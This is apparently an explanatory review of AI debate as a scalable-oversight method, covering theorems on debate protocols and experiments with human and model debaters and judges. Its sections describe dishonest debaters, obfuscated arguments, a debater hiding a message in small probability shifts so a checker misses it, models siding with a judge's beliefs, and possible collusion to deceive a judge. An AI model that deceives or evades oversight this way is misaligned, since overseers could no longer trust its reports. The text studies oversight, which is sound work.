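Some questions that are easy for a computer might still require the judge to read much more than log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question. Nobody has found such a question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why it would be hard to prove that one exists. If the judge had to read even log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 bits, any circuit of simple logic gates that answers the question would need at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound they cite for a specific problem of this kind is about 5*n*,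 so the proof would also be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the total. A judge can check an addition at a glance, but deciding whether a clause is fair may take an hour of reading about the law.

### What the second debater adds

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose protocols in which a single AI system, called the prover, has to convince the judge without an opponent. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and note that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in a given setting.

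Theorists have long known how to check purely mathematical computations efficiently. Those methods fail when some steps depend on a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can check every such computation efficiently. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check them all.

They get around this by assuming that the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers can't alter it. In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to all its questions and answers with a cryptographic code that prevents later changes. It then proves that the result follows from those answers, and the judge asks people a random sample of the questions. If changing 1% of the answers could never alter the result, a false result needs more than 1% of the answers to be false, and a sample of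 200 misses every false answer at most 13% of the time. This protocol assumes that the prover can't break the code, but others in the paper work even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

In the contract example, an opponent is most useful when the count is close. If only 300 clauses favour the landlord, a prover who claims a majority has to misjudge at least 201, and a small random sample will almost certainly include one of them. If 500 do, one false judgement is enough to create a majority, and a judge who checks 200 clauses at random will miss it 80% of the time, but Bob can point straight to it. Chen and colleagues argue that results based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and that asking several people the same question could help. This is reasonable for a survey but less so for a contract, where one bad clause can matter more than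 all the others.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give a more general account of what an opponent contributes. They ask whether a judge can check an AI system's conclusion without seeing the confidential data behind it. For example, an employer may want to know that a fitness-for-work assessment follows from an employee's medical records without reading them. The paper proves that such a check is impossible in general with a single prover, then extends the proof to debate. If the honest opponent is efficient, the judge can run the opponent's strategy itself. Alice then faces only the judge, as in the single-prover case, and the guarantees about true and false answers stay the same.

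A judge who is willing to do the second debater's work can therefore replace that debater in any debate of this kind. In the contract example, the judge would have to check 2,000 lines instead of one. In the noisy debate of 1,000 steps, Bob's 50 billion predicted answers would become 50 billion questions to people. The second debater greatly reduces the judge's work, but doesn't protect confidential data or extend the range of questions that a sufficiently patient judge could settle. The argument doesn't apply to debates in which an honest second debater needs unlimited computing power, because no judge could do that debater's work.

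Keeping the second debater also makes practical sense, because the judge can run the honest opponent's strategy only if somebody already has it, and developers hold debates during training partly to produce a system that is good at finding mistakes. Chiesa and colleagues suggest another substitute for the second debater. If a trusted party, such as a laboratory, digitally signs every answer it gives, a single prover can show that it has genuine answers without revealing them. The judge then has to trust the signer instead of an honest opponent.

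### Steering the judge with accurate statements

A debater may have many honest ways to win, and the rules don't determine which one it chooses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that uses this freedom to influence what the judge learns about something other than the question being debated. In the paper's example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly argues that it is, but selects evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the question wasn't about the cause.

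The same thing can happen with a contract. Suppose Alice has to name one unlawful clause in a contract that has several. Any of them is a correct answer, but she could always choose one that the tenant's lawyer wrote. Bob can't refute her, because she has said nothing false, and he has no reason to object, because the impression she creates doesn't affect who wins. In feature debate, by contrast, a debater selects facts to get a wrong answer accepted, and the opponent gains by supplying the missing ones.

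Holland and colleagues measure the effect in the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate. Alice wants to convey a one-bit hidden message, such as whether neglect caused the damage. She shifts every probability slightly up if the answer is yes and slightly down if it is no. If the shifts are small enough, they change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point, because an honest Bob can't tell them from ordinary sampling error. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of steps.

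With the published constants and *K* equal to 1, the largest shift that the theorem treats as safe for Alice is about 0.04 percentage points. If each step is close to a coin toss, an observer would need several million steps to read the message reliably. The calculation proves that accurate reports can carry a hidden message, but it is weak evidence that this method would matter in practice. Choosing which true evidence to mention, as in the bridge example, could influence a human judge within a few sentences, and the theorems don't measure that.

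Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob challenge the average error over a recent stretch of the debate as well as a single probability. Checking the average over *W* steps can detect a steady shift about √*W* times smaller than checking one probability can. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while an Alice who makes detectable shifts wins less than 1% of the time. Catching the 0.04-point shift takes a stretch of about 256 steps, and the judge has to examine all of them instead of one. The check also detects only errors that lean in one direction. A debater could keep the average error near zero by alternately raising and lowering its probabilities in a pattern known to whoever reads the message.

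## Protocols that ask how much an argument depends on each step

Brown-Cohen and Irving explain obfuscated arguments with the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. In recursive debate, the reviewer would probably lose. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but only by making the programmer justify every piece of the code in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the recursion and changes which debater has to find an error.

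### Alice has to say where Bob is wrong

Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim alone. Bob never has to give a reason or choose which subclaim to attack.

The scoring is zero-sum between Alice and Bob. In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new figures contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and the score depends on how far Bob's figure was from the judge's answer.

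Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false, that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent with each other, so Alice can only dispute one of the 90% figures. If she says the figure is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the subclaim turns out to be true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points when it turns out to be false. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says the figure is too high.

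Now suppose that the main claim and all ten subclaims are true, Alice knows this, and Bob gives the same figures as before. Alice says that one of the figures is too low and gains 0.1 points every time. She therefore scores higher when she is honest, even though Bob did the same thing in both debates and never found a flaw. When neither debater can locate the flaw in a false argument, the liar is now at a disadvantage.

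This works only if Bob knows about as much as Alice. If she knows which subclaim is false, she can pick one of the other nine, say that 90% is too low and collect the same 0.1 points as an honest debater. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. Bob would have no defence against a stronger or very different Alice.

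Another commenter worried about biased judges. Suppose people tend to disbelieve anything that sounds gloomy. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them so that the judge's answers contradict one another. Bob then loses points for either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, and hoped that other protocols could withstand some forms of it.

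### Why the argument has to be stable

In the example with ten subclaims, Bob could be completely wrong about the main claim while being only ten percentage points wrong about each subclaim. A longer argument lets him hide his error even better. If an honest argument has 1,024 steps that must all be true, and the debate halves it ten times, Bob can give each half a 50% chance of being true, each quarter a 75% chance, and so on. When the debate reaches a single step, his error is a tenth of a percentage point. Alice can gain only about 0.001 points from it, and any doubt the judge has about that step would matter more.

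Bob's lies are much harder to hide when the conclusion would still hold if a few subclaims were false. Suppose that 99 papers all support a claim, and a majority is enough to establish it. To deny the claim, Bob has to say that at least 50 of the papers don't support it. His error is then at least 50 percentage points for some paper, and Alice can pick that paper.

Stability measures this difference. An argument has stability factor ρ if misjudging every subclaim by some amount can make the judgment of the conclusion wrong by at most ρ times that amount. The factor is 10 for the argument whose ten subclaims must all be true, and about 2 for the argument from 99 papers that all support the claim.

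Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem's definition of stability in a July 2026 revision, because the original did not account for how Bob can link his doubts to one another. For example, a claim might be decided by a majority of three papers. All three support the claim, but Bob gives each a 10% chance of not supporting it.

| How Bob spreads his doubts | Chance he gives to the majority being against the claim |
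|---|---|
| Each paper fails independently of the others | 2.8% |
| All three fail together | 10% |
| They fail in pairs, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs | 15% |

The 2025 definition used the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, and required errors to shrink by at least half by the conclusion. The argument from three papers seems to pass this test, since 2.8% is less than half of 10%. But if Bob says that the papers fail in pairs, a 10-point error in each paper becomes a 15-point error in the conclusion. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows Bob to link the subclaims in any way, so errors in this argument can grow by a factor of 1.5. Under that definition, errors are never guaranteed to shrink, because Bob can always put all his doubt into one scenario in which every subclaim fails. The corrected theorem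 therefore allows errors to grow and takes that growth into account.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the debate lasts *d* rounds after Bob's opening estimate, and every step of Alice's argument has a stability factor of at most ρ. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so if Alice loses points because of Bob's early lies, she can win them back when the lies are exposed.

The first guarantee, completeness, is that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> points on average, whatever Bob does, provided she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. The second, soundness, is that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an honest Alice averages at least 1/16 of a point. If she answers only 80%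 of questions correctly, Bob can hold her average to about 1/20, so she gains by being right more often.

Only the first guarantee depends on stability. If every argument for the truth is fragile, an honest Alice may score too low, but she still can't gain by lying. Developers can tell from her average score whether training has worked, because a low score means either that she is often wrong or that she lacks stable arguments.

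The proof that a good enough Bob exists is less practical. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, then repeatedly adjusts his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Each adjustment requires knowing the truth, so nobody could carry out the procedure. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find him. The bound on his size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. This is manageable for a handful of subclaims but not for 99.

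Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. Alice has to commit first because her honest strategy works against any Bob, whereas the proof can construct a good Bob only for a given Alice. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

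Guan and Hou, whose small models failed to learn this protocol, followed that advice by updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. In their main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put most of them near 50% even though it could read the relevant passage. Models of three and eight billion parameters did no better. The researchers blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, but their experiment is a poor test of that explanation because the debaters couldn't yet write relevant subclaims.

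### Ninety-nine papers and a majority

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but also says which are true. The debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining her answers, such as a majority vote. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a random subclaim, and the debate continues on that one. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice loses if her answer to it was wrong.

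In the paper's example, an AI system has carried out a social science research project. Part of its analysis relies on a statistical assumption, which the judge will accept if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about a quarter, of finding one of those. If he repeats this ten times, he will catch her about 95% of the time.

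If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false one would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. The table shows how the amount of checking depends on her margin.

| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Bob's chance of catching one with a random pick | Sensitivity, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
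| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The designers of a debate set a limit on sensitivity. With a limit of 4, Alice needs to claim at least 66 papers.

This creates a problem when the truth is a narrow majority. Suppose 60 papers support the assumption. If Alice says so, her argument has a sensitivity of 5.5 and she loses, although she is right. If she adds six papers that don't support it, her argument passes the test, and each of Bob's picks has only a one in eleven chance of catching her. After ten picks, there is still nearly a 40% chance that he hasn't caught her. The theorem allows this because it guarantees a win for honesty only when the honest argument is within the limit. Raising the limit to 6 would let her tell the truth, but it would also let liars claim narrower majorities, which are harder to catch.

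### Measuring sensitivity

A majority vote treats every paper alike, but other rules don't. Suppose a bridge is safe if its foundations are sound and at least one of its two cables holds. Alice says that all three parts are fine. She could be wrong about the bridge because the foundations are bad or because both cables are. If Bob picked each part equally often, he would catch bad foundations only a third of the time. He does better by picking the foundations half the time and each cable a quarter of the time, which gives him at least a one in two chance of catching the problem in either case.

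The general method for finding these proportions uses fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers whose reversal would reverse her conclusion. For the bridge, the foundations alone form one such block, and the two cables together form another. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of no more than 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that the blocks can have:

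ρ = max Σ *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where every *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, the sum of *w*<sub>*B*</sub> over the blocks containing *i* is at most 1.

For the bridge, each of the two blocks can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 2. This number counts the different ways the conclusion could fail, including ones that partly overlap. When three papers all support a claim, any two of them form a sensitive block. Each pair can have a weight of ½, so ρ is 1.5, the same as the stability factor found earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the two quantities are always equal.

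This kind of problem, a linear program, has a twin with the same answer. In the twin, Bob gives each subclaim *i* an amount of attention *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, making sure that every sensitive block receives a total of at least 1, and uses as little attention as possible:

ρ = min Σ *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where every *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block *B*, the sum of *t*<sub>*i*</sub> over the subclaims in *B* is at least 1.

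Bob then picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, reversing all her false answers would correct it, so those answers form a sensitive block. The values of *t*<sub>*i*</sub> in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If Bob picks a false answer, Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, the chance that she is defending a falsehood in front of the judge is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument has 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, final subclaims. If ρ is 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one debate in 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64. Running about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time, and people would judge only one subclaim in each.

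The protocol doesn't help when an argument depends on every step being true. Splitting such an argument in half gives a sensitivity of 2 at each level, so Bob does no better than guessing when it is obfuscated.

The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its theorem applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier one covers average results over many questions, so Alice could still get away with wrong answers to some of them. When Alice has a stable argument, honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob no longer needs to tailor his strategy to Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make training more stable, though its results are purely theoretical.

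### A limit on any protocol of this kind

The paper also proves that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose Alice claims a majority of exactly 50 papers, and one of them is bad. If people's opinion of one paper reveals nothing about the others, the judge can learn about a paper only by asking about it. Ten questions will miss the bad paper 80% of the time, no matter how they are chosen.

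More generally, suppose an argument has *d* levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step. Even if the judge and an honest Bob work together, see the whole argument and ask people *m* questions, there will always be a false version whose probability of being accepted is within *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> of the true version's. To be right 90% of the time when ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, they need at least 52 questions. The new protocol needs about 150 debates with one question each to catch a liar 90% of the time, so a better design could use fewer questions but couldn't change how the number grows with ρ and *d*. The limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one question but Bob has to work out the answers to all the others.

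The method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit, though it doesn't use a second debater. A judge questions a single AI system and returns it to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. Like the earlier single-prover protocols, the method works only if changing a small share of people's answers couldn't alter the result. Guan and colleagues tested it using a program that recognises handwritten digits in place of human judgement. For computations that consulted this program up to 67 million times, the judge typically had to consult it only about 76 times.

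These limits come from the assumption about human judgement, but real judgement has patterns that a debater can learn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether a protocol could use this knowledge. In the current protocol, Bob needs to understand only how the argument fits together, so any insight he has into which subclaims are false is unused.

### Do important questions have stable arguments?

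The 2018 claim now depends on the honest debater finding a stable argument and being able to answer every question about it. Under that condition, lying is a worse strategy than telling the truth, even when nobody can find the flaw in the lie. If the truth has only fragile arguments, the honest debater loses too.

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe policy, and in Barnes's view the protocol still can't accept the honest arguments in the original physics examples. This seems right, although the new protocols make that policy practical, because the judge no longer has to recognise an obfuscated argument and Bob can calculate how fragile an argument is without understanding its subject.

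Many empirical questions probably have stable arguments. Researchers who combine the results of medical trials often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and readers rightly distrust a conclusion that depends on a single study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports every human judgement in it. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by giving several parts the same job and taking a majority vote. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time.

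But if all three copied the same source, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and the protocol can't detect the copying. The argument would look stable, and the debate could approve a wrong answer. Stability by itself is needed only for the protocol to be useful, but when it comes from a vote like this, safety depends on the evidence being independent. Someone has to judge whether it is, and that may be as hard as answering the original question. Examining each piece of evidence separately won't help, just as it didn't with the forty car reviews copied from one magazine.

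Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence, as Pfau said of his proposed test about textbook proofs. Barnes mentioned a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument that would convince a person. Mathematicians can create extra evidence for some problems by extending them with algebra, but Irving pointed out that this doesn't help if Alice can't answer the new questions.

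Claims that something has no faults of a certain kind are also difficult. A program has no backdoor, or hidden way in, only if every part of it is harmless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could defend code with many tests, so that the case for it doesn't rest on any single one. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, which tend to make several tests fail. But code with a backdoor that opens only for one secret password would pass them all. An honest programmer might therefore have no stable argument that the code is safe, and a debate under these rules would then reject the claim.

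## Experiments in which debaters see what the judge cannot

In 2018, AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so researchers couldn't test debate on the systems it was meant for. Irving and colleagues instead suggested giving the debaters information that the judge can't see and limiting how much of it they can pass on. The debaters' extra knowledge stands in for an ability to think better than the judge.

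Most of the experiments that followed use questions with two possible answers and assign one to each debater. The judge's accuracy therefore equals the honest side's win rate, and random guessing would score 50%.

### Debates about a handwritten digit

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few bright pixels picked at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

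Two programs then debated each image. Both could see the whole image, and they took turns showing the judge one bright pixel at a time. Before each move, a program simulated 10,000 continuations and scored them using the judge's responses. The programs were not trained to debate, but this search brought them much closer to optimal play than a person could get.

In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before either side revealed a pixel. The table shows how often the honest side won with and without this rule.

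| Pixels | Who moved first | Liar names its digit | Liar names nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest side | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Average | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Honest side | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Average | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The scoring favored the liar. The programs played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the image counted as a loss for the honest side if the liar won any of them.

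Requiring the liar to commit to a specific lie still made a large difference. Suppose the image shows a 3. If the liar has to say "8" at the start, the honest player needs only pixels that fit a 3 better than an 8. If the liar names nothing, it wins whenever the judge guesses any wrong digit, so the honest player's two or three pixels have to help rule out nine other digits. The liar can also wait to see which wrong digit looks most promising. Naming the lie in advance raised the honest player's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. It also cut the advantage of moving second from 14–17 points to about 3. In feature debate, a large advantage for the last speaker was a sign that the debate was failing, and here it appears in the version where lies succeed more often.

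In most of the lies that still worked, the liar claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels. An 8 covers most of the strokes of a 5, so nearly every bright pixel in a 5 also fits an 8. The best evidence against the lie is a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, and the honest player could find such a pixel but could not reveal it to the judge.

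The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reruns it against a tougher baseline, a single program that names what an image shows and picks four of its 36 squares as evidence. Here the programs choose their own answers, so the experiment measures how often playing to win leads them to choose the true one. Against a judge trained on random squares, the strongest debaters chose the truth more often than the strongest lone program, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points on six sets of images. But debate did hardly better than averaging the judge's output over every possible choice of four squares.

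The experimenters then trained judges on the squares the programs chose. With digits, the lone program and the best debates both reached about 94%. So an opponent protected a judge whose weaknesses were fixed, but added almost nothing once the judge had learned to allow for them. The judges were tiny networks and the debaters couldn't explain anything, so debates in words might turn out differently.

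### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Researchers moved to debates about text with QuALITY, a collection of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these debates in 2022. People served as debaters and judges, and each debate had only one or two turns. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

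Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with longer debates and more practised debaters. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 27,700 characters, and the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

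Their baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. The judges came fairly close to that after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

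The honest side lost about 25 debates, and most of the reasons look avoidable. In 46% of the losses, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Some losses had more than one cause. Few of the lies were beyond refuting, which is encouraging. But Michael and colleagues warn that the dishonest debaters may have played badly too, and that a more practiced debater might find a dishonest strategy that works.

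They also dropped the rule that one exposed flaw decides the debate, because honest debaters make mistakes. Judges instead tried to pick the answer marked as correct, and usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the lost debates, the honest debater was the one caught saying something false.

When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as a lone adviser, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Lying was therefore hard for GPT-4, but this gave debate no advantage, because judges could catch its lies without an opponent's help. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, and 35% of the material it quoted in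 debates repeated earlier quotations.

### Do more persuasive debaters help the truth?

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, greater skill should help honest debaters more than liars, so the honest side should win more often as both improve. When people replaced GPT-4, the honest side's win rate rose from 78% to 84%, while judges' accuracy in consultancy fell from 80% to 74%. Supporters of debate would hope for both changes, but either could be due to chance.

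Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with language models on both sides. They made debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one a judge preferred. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges then chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% in tests without a debate. The benefit extended to judges whose preferences had not been used to choose the arguments. Human judges also made fewer mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

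The comparison with consultancy made debate look better than it should have, though. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael said that the AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Since half the advisers defended a wrong answer, the judge could be right at most about 60% of the time.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* corrected this by training a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. The debaters, versions of Meta's Llama model, learned by debating copies of themselves, and the researchers measured skill by how often each version beat the others. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, and Michael said this was statistically clear only for debate, among the methods tested. Of the results from the reading tasks, this is probably the most direct support for the claim that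 lying is harder than refuting a lie, because training rewarded both sides for winning and the honest side gained more.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the ability of debaters and judges across many more models. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' strength had little effect. That is a weaker result than a rising win rate, but it would still mean that two stronger debaters are no more likely to mislead a judge than two weaker ones. They also compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system: the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. For a given gap in ability, oversight worked most often in debate, but in all four contests it worked less often as the supervised systems became stronger. Engels and colleagues add that their debaters always opposed each other, whereas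 advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Almost all these experiments force one side to defend the wrong answer. A real debater would choose its own answer, and it might choose whatever the judge already believes. When Carro and colleagues described a judge to a model whose opinions conflicted with the judge's, the model tended to pick the side the judge would probably favour. Their questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model would also abandon an answer it knew was correct.

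### What the quotations do for the honest side

Suppose a liar says that the hero of a story never leaves the spaceship. Both debaters have the whole text, so the honest one can find and quote the sentence in which she steps onto the moon. Yellow highlighting guarantees to the judge that the quotation is real, so one short quotation can be enough to refute the lie. The experiments therefore provide most of what an easy refutation needs, and the judge mainly has to work out what the quotations mean.

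Michael and colleagues made the task harder by choosing questions that readers couldn't answer from one or two sentences. A liar could then quote real sentences out of context, but the honest debater could supply the context with quotations the judge could also trust. The honest debater has no similar evidence against an obfuscated argument, where neither debater knows which step is false, or in a debate about a forecast, where the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. We therefore can't use the honest debaters' 84% win rate on stories to estimate their win rate in those cases.

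Two comparisons suggest that the quotations matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of it came from retrieving evidence rather than checking arguments. A hidden source also gives the liar more freedom when the evidence isn't verified. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debate questions about a picture that the judge can't see, and the paper warns that an eloquent model can describe things that aren't there and lead the judge to a false conclusion.

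*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports that a little verification can be worse than none. The experiment used fictional source texts and let the experimenter adjust how much more the debaters knew than the judge.

Researchers at New York University tried to replace the gap in information with a real gap in skill. They asked people who had never programmed to judge which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while language models argued for each one. *NYU code debates update postmortem* reports that the researchers ran two pilots and then dropped the project in that form.

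### Mathematics, code and logic with nothing hidden

Language models made such experiments easier, because a weaker model can judge stronger ones while seeing everything they see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Elasky and colleagues describe debate's gains over consultancy on these tasks as smaller than its gains on hidden texts. On the tasks with nothing hidden, debate also did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

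Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be highly accurate but would give it no reason to be honest. They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. In the version they report, the score is twice the difference between the probability that the judge gives a true answer when an agent defends it and the probability that the judge gives a false answer when an agent defends that one. It ranges from −2 to 2.

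The test used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debaters were two versions of Claude 3.5, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Advantage of truth over falsehood |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| The judge questions one adviser (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 |

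A score of 1.24 means that the judge, working alone, gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%. Debate raised this to about 85%, so it rewarded honesty more than any other method, but only slightly more than asking the judge directly. Questioning a single adviser made the results much worse, apparently because GPT-4o-mini was easy to manipulate in conversation. Debate results looked better with more capable debaters, but so did results from reading a single argument, so the trend doesn't depend on having an opponent. Extra turns made no difference, perhaps because the problems were too simple to need them.

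Elasky and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of it said whether it agreed. Each argued for its own view, so neither had to lie, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much higher judges scored when they heard both models than when they heard only the proposer. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

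| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (could be chance) |
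| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. A large gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough, since the last pair has a wider gap than the first and gained nothing. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked less themselves after a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

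Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The critic could point to an input on which the code failed, or to an example in the puzzle that the proposed rule got wrong. These counterexamples are short witnesses too, even though the experiment hid nothing from the judge. Later rounds of argument brought no measurable benefit, so these debates test whether a judge can follow one good objection more than whether an honest debater can still win after a long exchange.

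Suitable questions are hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that many existing collections were either too easy for current models or had wrong answers marked as correct.

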